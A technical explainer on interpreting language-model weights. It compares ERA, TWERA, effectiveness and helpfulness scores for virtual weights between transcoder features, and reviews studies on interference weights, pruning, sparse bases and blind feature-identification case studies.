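Both corrections also remove the effect of a source feature's arbitrary scale. With a ReLU, we can double the feature's encoder and bias and halve its decoder without changing what the transcoder computes. This halves the feature's outgoing virtual weights, so a ranking by raw weight would change. ERA and TWERA stay the same because the feature's activation doubles. They still depend on the target's scale, because rescaling the target the same way doubles the score of every connection into it. They are therefore safer for ranking the inputs to one target than for comparing connections into different targets.

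### Four sources and one target

An invented example shows what the correction does. In a dataset of 1,000 tokens, the target feature is active on 10, with an activation of 2 each time. Four earlier features have virtual weights onto the target.

| Source | Virtual weight | When it is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | never with the target | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | at 4 on 8 of the target's 10 tokens | 0.016 | 1.6 |
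| C | 0.02 | at 10 on every token | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| D | −4 | only where it silences the target | 0 | 0 |

For B, the source's activation on the target's tokens adds up to $8\times4=32$. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.032, and multiplying by the weight of 0.5 gives an ERA of 0.016. The mean product of the two activations is $8\times4\times2/1000=0.064$, and the target's mean activation is $10\times2/1000=0.02$. Their ratio is 3.2, and multiplying it by the weight gives a TWERA of 1.6.

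TWERA is exactly 100 times ERA here because the target is active on 1% of tokens and always at the same strength. The order by size of raw weight is D, A, B, C. After either correction, the order is B, then C, with A and D tied at zero.

ERA and TWERA have the same drawback that Dunefsky and colleagues saw in averaging the connections between SAE features. If B were active at 3.2 on all ten of the target's tokens, instead of at 4 on eight of them, neither score would change. But the weight of 0.5 is constant, so all the variation comes from the source's activation, which is easy to inspect.

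### The game feature after reordering

Ameisen and colleagues used TWERA to reorder the game feature's connections in the 18-layer model, which made the list much easier to interpret. Another feature for naming games and the one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated features, like source A, dropped out.

One reordered list is weak evidence that the raw weights contained these connections. Features that are active together tend to concern the same subject, so a list ranked by co-activation alone might look sensible even if the weights were random. A better test would compare the TWERA ranking with one computed from the same co-activation data but shuffled weights. People would rate the connections without knowing which list they came from. Ameisen and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

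Both measures also cover only a weight's effect on the target feature. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses them as proxies for the weight's effect on the model's predictions, which assumes that large effects on features carry through to the output.

### Tiny weights from busy features

Ameisen and colleagues plotted TWERA against the raw weights and found that many extremely small weights had strong TWERA values. Besides removing large interference weights, the correction substantially changed which connections looked important, and much of that change came from the co-activation data.

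Source C ranks above A, even though its weight is 150 times smaller, because C is always active. If C's activation were 100 instead of 10, its TWERA would be 2 and it would also outrank B.

A weight of 0.02 may well be due to chance, since random unit vectors in a residual stream as wide as Gemma-2-2B's often have an inner product that large. Multiplying the weight by a large activation doesn't make it any less likely to be due to chance.

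C adds 0.2 to the target's pre-activation on all 1,000 tokens, including the 990 where the target stays off. It therefore works like a constant bias, which can bring the target closer to its threshold but can't help distinguish one text from another. B is more informative if it is mostly inactive on those 990 tokens. ERA and TWERA don't capture this difference because they don't compare the source's activation on the target's tokens with its activation on the rest.

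One way to limit the problem is to use the corrected score only as a filter, then rank the remaining connections by their raw weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* does this with its own measures. In the example, a cut-off of 0.1 on TWERA would remove A and D and leave B, with a raw weight of 0.5, far ahead of C, with 0.02. This helps with sources that are often active, but it can't restore D.

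### Why inhibition disappears

D has the largest weight of the four in magnitude and may well have the most influence on when the target fires. Suppose D is active at 2 on 20 tokens, and the target's other inputs on those tokens add up to 6. D contributes $-4\times2=-8$, which brings the total to $-2$, so the target stays off. D and the target are never active together, so both corrections multiply D's weight by zero.

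If D were a weaker inhibitor, with a weight of $-1$, it would contribute $-2$ on those 20 tokens and leave the target active at 4. Its ERA would then be $20\times2\times(-1)/1000=-0.04$, which is larger in magnitude than B's. The corrections therefore register inhibition that reduces a target's activation but miss inhibition that switches the target off, so the more reliably a feature suppresses its target, the more its connection looks like interference.

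Ameisen and colleagues point out that this is the global form of a problem with attribution graphs, which show only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question, a researcher needs to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but the graph omits those features because they are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known name, such as Michael Jordan, and one about an unknown name, "Michael Batkin". They looked at features active on at least one prompt in each pair.

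This works when a researcher already suspects what to compare. A map of all connections needs a method that doesn't require a hypothesis, and the simplest fixes fail. Lowering the cut-off doesn't help because A and D both score exactly zero. Keeping every large negative weight doesn't help either, because interference produces negative weights as easily as positive ones. Searching for pairs of common features that co-activate less often than chance would also pick up features about unrelated subjects, even though neither suppresses the other.

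### Counterfactual attribution

A more principled repair is the counterfactual calculation that *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses for weights into features, which compares the target's activation with and without the connection. Averaged over a dataset, the effect is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\theta(u_t)-\theta(u_t-z_sV_{st})\big],$$

where $u_t$ is the target's pre-activation and $\theta$ is the nonlinearity. For simplicity, let $\theta$ be a ReLU in the four-source example.

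- Without D, the target's pre-activation on D's 20 tokens would rise from $-2$ to 6. The effect on each token is $0-6=-6$, and the average over the dataset is $-0.12$.
- Without B, the target would fall from 2 to 0 on 8 tokens. The average effect is 0.016, the same as B's ERA.
- Without C, the target would fall from 2 to 1.8 on its 10 tokens, for an average effect of 0.002.
- Without A, nothing changes. A's contribution is positive and the target is off even with it, so removing it can only push the pre-activation lower.

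Now D has the largest effect and A still has none. As with A, a positive weight has no direct effect on the target's activation in a dataset where the two features never co-activate. Only negative weights can affect the target without co-activation.

The counterfactual version also corrects some overestimates. Suppose a source supplies 5 to a target whose other inputs add up to $-3$, so the target's activation is 2. ERA counts the full 5, but removing the source would only lower the activation from 2 to 0.

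In the tiny transformer, this calculation gives credit to the negative weights that stop the newline feature from firing on other whitespace.

The repair is only partial because it removes one connection at a time. Suppose a second inhibitor also contributes $-8$ on D's tokens. The total is now $-10$, and removing either inhibitor raises it only to $-2$. The target stays off, so each inhibitor scores zero even though the two together silence it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching a prompt for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active, which would miss these cases for the same reason. Testing pairs or larger groups of inhibitors would find some of them, but the number of groups grows very quickly.

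The counterfactual effect also takes much more computation than ERA. ERA uses only the features that are active together, and the weight multiplies the total. The counterfactual effect depends on the weight inside the nonlinearity, so no single co-activation statistic is enough. For every active source, we need the pre-activation of every later target, including inactive ones. With 88 active features out of 10 million, that could mean hundreds of millions of pairs per token, compared with at most 3,828 for ERA. The calculation is feasible for the tiny transformer, which has only 4,096 transcoder features.

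### Is a corrected weight still input-invariant?

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia and colleagues mainly criticize TWERA for being sensitive to the dataset that supplies the co-activation statistics. Because TWERA values often differ greatly from the raw weights, they also regard the method as less reliable for an analysis based entirely on weights.

The example shows how large the effect can be. In another set of 1,000 tokens, A is active at 0.6 on all ten of the target's tokens, and the figures for the target and the other sources are the same as before. A's TWERA rises from 0 to 1.8, which puts it ahead of B, even though neither the model nor the transcoder has changed.

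Adding text on which the target is never active changes ERA but not TWERA. If we add 9,000 such tokens, B's ERA falls from 0.016 to 0.0016, while its TWERA stays at 1.6. TWERA does depend on which of the target's contexts the dataset includes, and in what proportions. If a feature responds to both legal contracts and software licences, for example, its strongest inputs by TWERA could be quite different in a collection of court documents and a collection of code.

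One argument for the correction is that an unused weight doesn't describe how the model behaves on the data. A's raw weight of 3 is the same for every input, but it never affects the target on the original 1,000 tokens, so including it in a description of the model's behaviour on those tokens would be inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues say they would like global weights to be independent of context and also to capture the model's behaviour in all possible contexts. Raw weights meet the first condition but not the second. Corrected weights come closer to describing behaviour, but only in contexts like those in the dataset.

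I side with Golimblevskaia and colleagues about the label and with Ameisen and colleagues about the practice.

TWERA summarises how a connection behaves on a particular dataset, so it should not be called "input-invariant". But raw weights without activation data can't distinguish connections between features that are active together from connections between features that rarely are. It makes sense to give both numbers for each connection, as Ameisen and colleagues did when they plotted the game feature's raw weights next to its TWERA values. Readers can then see whether a connection ranks highly because its weight is large or because its source feature is often active.

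A connection that matters only for a rare trigger could easily score zero. If two features never co-activate in 150 million tokens, and we treat the tokens as independent, we can be 95% confident only that they co-activate less than about once in 50 million tokens. The real limit is looser because tokens from the same document are not independent.

WeightLens doesn't need a dataset, but it can't always show whether a connection is meaningful. For example, Golimblevskaia and colleagues acknowledge that without analysing inputs, they can't determine whether the matplotlib feature's strong weight from the "plots" feature is meaningful.

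A second tool, CircuitLens, handles features that depend on context, and it does need a dataset. It collects texts that activate a feature and uses attribution to find which earlier tokens contributed. Its descriptions were best with a dataset of 2.3 billion tokens, but those from 24 million tokens were still competitive with descriptions from older methods. Adding the tokens that WeightLens had found from the weights made the results less sensitive to the choice of dataset.

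## Which virtual weights matter to a trained model's predictions?

ERA and TWERA measure a weight's effect only on its target feature, and other paths may outweigh that feature's effect on the output. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson scored weights by their effect on the output. Their model was small enough for them to score every weight.

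### One layer, 331 million virtual weights

The model is a single-layer transformer with no normalisation or biases. It has a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads, an MLP with 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 2.9 million parameters. Turner, Wu and Batson trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

They then replaced the MLP with a transcoder that has 4,096 features. On each token, they add a separate correction for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, and they do not score this correction. The model has 5,120 inputs, made up of 4,096 tokens and 1,024 possible positions. Every connection belongs to one of six families.

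| From | To | Route | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Output token | direct | 21.0 million |
| Input | Feature | direct | 21.0 million |
| Feature | Output token | direct | 16.8 million |
| Input | Output token | attention (OV), four heads | 83.9 million |
| Input | Feature | attention (OV), four heads | 83.9 million |
| Input | Input | attention scores (QK), four heads | 104.9 million |

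With these weights and the correction, the expanded model computes exactly what the original does. It has over 100 times as many numbers as the original has parameters.

### Effectiveness

The first score, effectiveness, estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without a given weight. The exact measure of that change would be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Turner, Wu and Batson use a second-order approximation to it. If $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit on a given token, and $p$ lists the output probabilities, then

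$$\mathrm{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

The formula uses the variance of $a$ because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A weight $w$ into a single output token $j$ changes only one logit, by $sw$, where $s$ is the source's activation. The formula then becomes

$$\mathrm{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

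For an input token, $s$ is 1 where the token is present and 0 elsewhere. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero when the model gives token $j$ a probability near 0 or 1. A large weight onto a token therefore has almost no effectiveness if that token is never plausible when the source is active.

For a weight into a feature, the calculation uses the counterfactual method from the last section to find how much the feature's activation would change, then multiplies that change by the feature's output weights.

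QK weights need one more step, because removing one shifts attention between positions. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions, and a QK weight adds 1 to the first position's score. Without the weight, the first position would receive 27% of the attention and the second 73%. If the two positions supply the same information, this shift doesn't change the output, so the weight has no effectiveness. The formula for QK weights is rougher than those for the other families because it treats repeated uses of the same token in a text as independent and assumes that the shift in attention switches no features on or off.

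### Helpfulness

Effectiveness doesn't show whether a weight makes the predictions better or worse. The second score, helpfulness, is the loss test from the toy networks: the average rise in loss when we remove the weight. The loss on a token is $-\log p_t$, where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. For a weight into output token $j$, removal changes the loss by

$$\Delta\ell = \log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}[j=t].$$

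If $w$ is positive, the first term is negative, because removing the weight shifts probability from $j$ to the other tokens. The second term is the increase in loss from removing the weight when $j$ is the correct token.

Suppose the token "IN" has a weight of 2 onto "utions" and a weight of 1 onto "E". Wherever "IN" occurs, the model gives "utions" a probability of 0.00002 and "E" a probability of 0.1. The effectiveness of the first weight is then 0.00004, and that of the second is 0.045, over 1,000 times as large. If "utions" is never the next token, removing its weight lowers the loss by about 0.00002. If "E" is the next token 10% of the time, removing its weight raises the loss by about 0.035.

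Combining the two ideas shows when a weight into an output token can do harm, although the study doesn't spell this out. Its helpfulness equals

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}] + w\,\mathbb{E}\big[s\,(\mathbf{1}[j=t]-p_j)\big],$$

where KL is the exact change that effectiveness approximates. The first part is never negative. The second part is zero if the model gives token $j$ the right probability, on average, where the source is active. A positive weight can therefore be harmful only if the model already overestimates $j$ in those contexts. Training would shrink such a weight if it could adjust the weight separately, but weight superposition prevents that.

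Helpfulness takes much more computation to measure than effectiveness. The formula above covers only the three families of weights that end in an output token. For the other 210 million weights, measuring helpfulness requires removing each weight and running the model again.

Measuring how much a weight helps predictions takes a lot of text, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Averages of a weight's effect over batches of 16,384 tokens typically fell on both sides of zero, even for weights that were clearly helpful overall. The helpfulness estimate for each weight in the random samples used a billion tokens. A single pass over 537 million tokens was enough to score the effectiveness of all 331 million weights.

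### A large weight that only does harm

The study's main example is "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter, which appears in the capitalised titles of some academic papers in the training data. When the model reaches "IN", it correctly predicts "E" as the last token, but none of the three paths to the output gives "E" its highest score. The direct path from the input scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path scores "ely" highest, and the MLP path scores "ATION" highest. The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly highly.

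The direct path includes a weight from the token "IN" to each output token, and the largest of these is to "utions". In the model's training set, "utions" never follows "IN". Since the weight is positive and its target is never correct, it can only raise the loss, by the formula for $\Delta\ell$.

This example is strong evidence for interference because it doesn't involve the transcoder. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so a badly chosen feature can't explain the strange weight. It's less clear how long such a weight would last. The model's loss was still falling when training ended, so further training might have reduced some harmful weights. But in the toy networks of Olah and colleagues, longer training gave the interference more structure without removing it.

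The "utions" weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner, Wu and Batson sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T". The other top tokens were also upper-case endings that could plausibly follow "IN".

The weights from "IN" are roughly normally distributed, and the median weight is about a third the size of the largest. Effectiveness varies far more, ranging over ten orders of magnitude, and its median is 10,000 times smaller than its maximum. But there is no gap in its values that would suggest a natural cut-off.

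A virtual weight's size is sometimes a good guide to how much it helps the model's predictions. For example, one transcoder feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights are onto the East Asian full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are very helpful. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens in Latin script, such as "European". Sorting this feature's weights by effectiveness instead of size gives almost the same list.

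A third feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights connect to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic-script weights down, but other harmful weights remain near the top among the helpful ones. Because effectiveness is unsigned, it can be high for a weight that has a large effect on plausible tokens but pushes predictions in the wrong direction on average.

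Weights into features inside the model, such as the newline feature, are generally less effective than weights into output tokens, but the researchers found the same mixture among these internal weights. A reader who looks only at the largest weights would understand the Chinese feature, misread the French one and learn little about "IN".

### Helpful and harmful weights across the whole model

To see whether these examples were typical, Turner, Wu and Batson measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from the six families, chosen so that the most effective were well represented. The least effective weights had helpfulness near zero. Weights in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and all the sampled weights at the top were helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Sorting by raw size gave a similar gap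 in only some families.

This is consistent with the French feature if the weights that rank highly for that feature rank only near the middle of their family. The sample also averages fewer than 200 weights per family, so it could easily have missed a few harmful weights near the top.

In a second random sample of 7,765 weights, about 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect, and the remaining 40% or so had negative mean helpfulness. The 47.6% is weak evidence that those weights help, because about half of the active weights would come out positive even if their measured helpfulness were pure noise. Tens of percent of the weights are still helpful when counting only those whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. But with a billion tokens of data, even a negligible effect can pass this test.

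Helpful weights are only slightly more common than harmful ones in the sample, but their total effect is about 13 times as large. The positive values, which come from helpful weights, add up to $1.44\times10^{-4}$ nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms), and the negative values add up to $1.12\times10^{-5}$ in magnitude.

### How many weights can the model lose?

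The next experiment removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. The complete model has a loss of 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens.

| Share of weights kept | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

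A rise of 0.011 means that the probability the model gives the correct token falls by about 1% of its original value, and a rise of 0.070 means a fall of about 7%. So most virtual weights hardly matter, even when they are all removed at once. Removing the smallest weights first did much more damage at every level. This was also true within each family, except among the negative weights from features to output tokens.

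But even with only 15% of its weights, the pruned model has about 17 times as many numbers as the original transformer has parameters. At 1%, the two are about the same size, but the pruned model performs much worse.

Turner, Wu and Batson also asked how few weights could provide most of the benefit. In their sample, the most helpful 2.43% of all weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6% account for 99%. If the sample is representative, these shares correspond to about 8 million and 45 million weights. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights separately. Nobody has built the 8-million-weight model and measured its loss, because choosing its weights would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million.

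Eight million weights would still be a lot for people to read, especially for a one-layer model that can barely write English. But each of these weights has a named source and target, unlike the original parameters. If most of them made sense, they might be easier to understand than the 2.9 million uninterpretable parameters, even though there are more of them.

### Is the filter or the basis at fault?

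Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that a better way of scoring individual weights would not make the model much sparser. Helpfulness, their most direct measure, suggests that tens of percent of the weights do something useful, and pruning by effectiveness can already reach about that density before the loss gets worse. They conclude that the problem lies in the basis, meaning the set of units that the weights connect.

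The choice of basis can make a model look dense. Suppose a model has one rule: a token that ends a word makes any token that begins a word more likely. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, a table of token-to-token weights needs a million entries to express this rule. If the basis also had a unit for "a word has just ended", 1,000 weights into that unit and 1,000 out of it would be enough. Filtering the table could not produce this smaller description, because each of the million weights helps the model's predictions.

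The argument is persuasive as an explanation of how density could arise. It's weaker as a reason to give up on better filters.

One problem with the helpfulness measure is that it removes a single weight at a time. The newline feature's two position inputs, for example, nearly cancel. Removing only one upsets that balance and may raise the loss, so each can count as helpful even though the model might do just as well without both. Conversely, if two weights have the same effect, removing either one may change little, but removing both could raise the loss a lot. The share of individually helpful weights is therefore not a firm lower limit on how many weights a good description needs.

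The study's totals also leave more room for a better filter than its conclusion suggests. Scaling the sample up to all 331 million weights gives about 6.1 nats of help and 0.5 nats of harm. If the effects added up, keeping only the most helpful 2.43% would remove 0.6 nats of help and all 0.5 nats of harm, raising the loss by only about 0.14. Pruning by effectiveness had to keep six times as many weights to hold the rise to 0.07. This calculation is rough, since the effects don't simply add up and a few very helpful weights could dominate the sample, but it doesn't suggest that effectiveness is close to the best possible filter.

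Arora and colleagues also object that testing each weight separately ignores how weights interact. Their jointly learned scores worked well on the toy model of interference, but nobody has tried them on the 331 million weights here.

One risk of a learned filter is that it can assemble a circuit that works but that the original model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on small language models with a learned pruning method. Drori used the method to look for a circuit that continues a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Although this task is nonsense, pruning produced a circuit of about 30 units with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task of choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 10 units.

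Drori also ran the pruning 100 times on a task in which a sentence mentions two people of opposite genders and the model has to choose the right pronoun. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, while the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. A circuit would behave this way if it always chose the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. A low loss in a sparser model therefore isn't enough to show that a filter has kept the right weights. Effectiveness is less prone to this problem, because computing it doesn't involve searching for a combination that happens to work.

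### What a better basis might look like

A better transcoder could make some of the virtual weights sparser. Turner, Wu and Batson acknowledge that several of the current transcoder's features are polysemantic, and a feature with two unrelated meanings needs the connections of both. But 63% of the virtual weights connect inputs to output tokens or to other inputs, without involving a transcoder feature, so better features couldn't make them sparser. Making those weights sparser would require units for groups of tokens, such as languages or parts of speech, and probably something better than whole attention heads, which the researchers suspect are also polysemantic.

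Features can also be too narrow. In *Sparsely Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Drori (2025) trained transcoders for the six-layer model Pythia-70m along with a mask that permanently switches off most of the virtual weights. In the run that Drori examined most closely, a typical feature kept around 100 incoming connections. Drori found that the dictionaries sometimes split a useful concept into many narrow ones. A later feature that depends on whether a text mentions an animal may then need separate connections from "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of others. This supports the idea that the basis inflates the number of connections, but the experiment was inconclusive because reconstruction error remained high and many features were never active.

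Shabalin and Piotrowski report a small example of duplication. For a prompt where the model predicts "red", the pruned attribution graph included several features from one of their transcoders that all activated most strongly on the word "red". If several features share one meaning, a map of fixed weights shows several connections where one might be enough.

The most direct test would change the basis while keeping the model and ranking method fixed. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) came close to this with SAEs in *SCALAR*. They ranked the connections between two sets of features by their average influence on data, removed them in order and measured how much the model's output changed. Their "staircase" SAEs let each layer reuse the features of all earlier layers, so a feature that persists across layers doesn't need a new copy in each one. Relative to the number of possible connections,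 these SAEs scored about 60% better than standard ones.

But a staircase SAE has more features, so its results are divided by a larger number of possible connections. Without that division, it did better than the standard SAE across the model's feedforward block in the first layer and worse in the other three. The choice of features clearly affects how many connections matter, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone has found a much sparser basis.

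A more radical option is to change the units. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple components that add up to the original weights. They trained the components so that any combination of components not needed for a given text can be removed, even one chosen to do as much damage as possible. This guards against the circuits that worried Drori.

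The components gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active units than transcoders did, and they showed less splitting. They also covered attention, including computations spread over several heads. This is good evidence that better units exist, but it doesn't show how many connections between them matter. Turner, Wu and Batson expect that virtual weights between such components would have interference too.

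Another approach is to train a model to be sparse from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training. On 20 simple Python tasks, the circuits they extracted were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. In one circuit, four components decide whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Only 41 connections link them to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of those. A researcher might be able to work out a circuit like this from the weights alone.

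Such models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Their work shows that a language model can have sparse weights, but not that an ordinary model has an undiscovered sparse description. They have begun to link sparse models to existing dense ones, but those results are preliminary.

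Weights in sparse models aren't always interpretable either. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed individual MLP weights and asked a language model to describe the contexts in which the predictions changed. They then restored each weight only in the contexts that matched its description. A weight passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. On new text, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

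Sparse training helped a lot, but most surviving weights still had no short description that worked. Virtual weights might do better on such a test because people can often interpret the features at both ends. No one has yet run a comparable test on the virtual weights that remain after pruning by effectiveness.

The evidence supports part of the better-basis argument. Features that split or duplicate concepts add connections, and one rule about groups of tokens can fill a large table of weights. But Turner, Wu and Batson studied one model in one basis, so their results can't show how much of the density comes from the basis and how much from the model's computation. The results also can't rule out a filter that selects weights jointly and needs far fewer of them.

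### Why the scores don't yet work on large models

Effectiveness is much easier to calculate because this model has only one layer. A transcoder feature can influence the output only through its own output weights, so a change in the feature converts directly into a change in the logits. In a deeper model, the feature would also influence later features and attention patterns, in ways that depend on the text. Normalisation would add another dependence on the text.

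The number of weights is an even bigger obstacle. Scoring every pair of units is feasible for 331 million pairs but not for the hundreds of trillions in the largest CLTs. Olah and colleagues worry that interpretability may eventually need dictionaries with billions of features, which would mean around $10^{18}$ pairs.

It's also unclear how far the percentages would carry over to larger models. Random directions overlap less in a wider residual stream, but larger models also have far more pairs of features and longer paths between them. The finding most likely to carry over is that the most effective weights are mainly helpful, because training should correct a weight most strongly when its effect on the loss is large.

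For now, researchers who work on large models use scores that take less compute. Turner, Wu and Batson found that effectiveness closely tracked a modified version of ERA in the tiny model, which gives some support to this practice. In a May 2026 update from Anthropic, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner used TWERA to list the later features that a given feature influences most. They wanted to know which of several similar-looking features would change a model's answer if suppressed.

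In one test, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each of ten groups of three to five. On a scale where 0 means that the right feature always came first and 1 that it always came last, Opus scored 0.457 when it was given only the texts that activate each feature. Adding the downstream features from TWERA lowered the score to 0.381, while adding the feature's top output tokens instead lowered it only to 0.446. Ten groups is a very small sample, and 0.381 is still much closer to the 0.5 that random rankings would average than to a perfect score.

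## How well do fixed weights predict what happens on a particular prompt?

Effectiveness and TWERA are averages over a dataset, but a researcher who looks up a feature's fixed links often wants to understand what the model does on one text. The links might help predict which sources drive the feature on that text, whether the feature fires there, or what kind of text it responds to in general.

Virtual weights best predict which sources drive a feature when those sources are equally active at the target's position. In that case, a source with twice the weight of another contributes twice as much through the residual-direct path. But sources are rarely equally active, and each one's contribution is its weight multiplied by its activation. Suppose a France feature has a weight of 2 from a Paris feature and 1 from a French cooking feature. In a travel guide, where the Paris and cooking activations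 are 4 and 1, the contributions are 8 and 1. In a recipe, where the activations are 1 and 4, the contributions are 2 and 4. Ranking the sources by weight would therefore identify the larger contributor correctly in the travel guide but not in the recipe.

Most source features contribute nothing on a given token because they are inactive. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, about six of the 16,384 features are active on a typical token. Chance alone would give a later target about 22 unusually large weights from that layer. If those 22 sources are active no more often than the others, at least one of them is active on fewer than one token in 100. An attribution graph can therefore look much cleaner than a list of weights for the same target.

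No single weight settles whether the target fires, because that depends on the total of all its inputs and on the normalisation divisor.

Predicting what kind of text a feature responds to takes the most steps, because a researcher has to follow the feature's links back through earlier features to tokens. WeightLens does this automatically for features that respond to single tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues did it by hand, including for some features that depend on context.

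### Identifying features without seeing the text

Dunefsky and colleagues picked features at random from the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers and tried to work out what each one responded to before reading any text that activated it. They wanted to avoid confirmation bias, since someone who has already read the texts may look only for circuits that fit them. These "blind case studies" had three rules:

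- The researchers could not see the tokens in any prompt and had to refer to them by number.
- They could run the model on the prompts and use the resulting activations and circuits.
- They could use any input-invariant information, including de-embeddings.

In a sample of 12,800 prompts, 11 produced an activation above 11 in one feature. In one of these prompts, the feature fired on token 37. Two first-layer features contributed strongly at that position, and the top entries in both de-embeddings were variants of the semicolon. Attention also carried contributions from earlier positions, including those from a first-layer feature for opening brackets at token 31, the layer-6 surname feature at token 35 and a first-layer feature for years at token 36.

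This suggested a semicolon in an academic citation. A second prompt gave a similar pattern and a feature whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". When the researchers then looked at the texts, they found "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" in the first prompt and no top example that contradicted their guess.

The researchers seem to have reached this correct answer partly by mistaking token 35 for part of a surname. The circuit also contained features for "P" at token 32 and "ck" at token 34, so token 35 was apparently the comma after "Poeck". The surname feature's fixed links showed what information it carried, but not which token it was active on.

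Many of the top examples had a comma before the year, but the circuits had never included a comma feature. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore tried "(Leisman, 1976;" with and without the comma. The activation was 12.5 with the comma and 12.1 without it, so the comma hardly mattered, which would have been difficult to tell from the examples alone. When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs, the comma still made little difference, but the activation fell to about 4.9 in both cases, roughly 40% of its original strength.

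The citation study relied heavily on information from the prompts. First-layer features tend to respond to single tokens, so knowing which ones are active can reveal much of the text. For most of the other features, the researchers did not allow themselves any input-dependent information about the first layer. They could still look up fixed links from first-layer features, but not whether those features were active.

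The paper's main text mentions nine studies in one place and eight in another. Its appendix lists nine, seven of them restricted.

| Study | Guess | What the feature fires on | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Semicolons in academic citations | As guessed | Success |
| Ordinary | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| Restricted | The single token "All" | As guessed | Success |
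| Restricted | "Told" or "said in an interview" | As guessed | Success |
| Restricted | "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | As guessed | Success |
| Restricted | Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | As guessed | Success |
| Restricted | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal language | Not offering or providing things in general | Mostly a success |
| Restricted | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | Local context | Failure |
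| Restricted | "Biology" as a subject of study | Subjects such as chemistry, psychology and economics, as well as biology | Failure |

The "All" feature was easy to interpret because context hardly mattered. The largest contribution from the current token was 3.5, while the largest from the context was 0.23. In the "estimated" study, much of the input came through attention from earlier tokens. Some of the fixed weights through attention heads linked the feature to others for "airport", "resulted" and "crowds", which the researchers could not fit into one explanation. Their guess about the feature matched many of the texts that activated it most strongly, but many of the texts that activated it more weakly were quite different. Across the studies, they found links through attention harder to interpret than links at the same position.

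The "caught" feature shows that a strong fixed link to a word doesn't mean the feature fires on that word. Its main input came from a layer-7 feature with strong fixed links from first-layer features for "caught", "captured" and "catch". These links led to the guess that the "caught" feature also fires on synonyms, but its top examples contained none.

The "caught" feature also depended on grammar. Its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". Replacing the earlier MLPs with transcoders changed these activations to 16.5 and 9.0, which removed more than half of the difference between the two sentences. Weights between transcoder features can't explain the part of this difference that the transcoders don't reproduce.

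These results are encouraging but provide only weak evidence about how well fixed weights alone predict what happens on a prompt. Even the restricted studies used later features' activations and attention patterns from real prompts. Every study also began with prompts on which the feature fired strongly, so none tested whether the weights predict when it stays off. The researchers judged their own guesses and did not repeat the exercise with shuffled weights. Seven of the nine guesses were at least mostly right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 97% for the success rate.

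### Do strong weights appear in attribution graphs?

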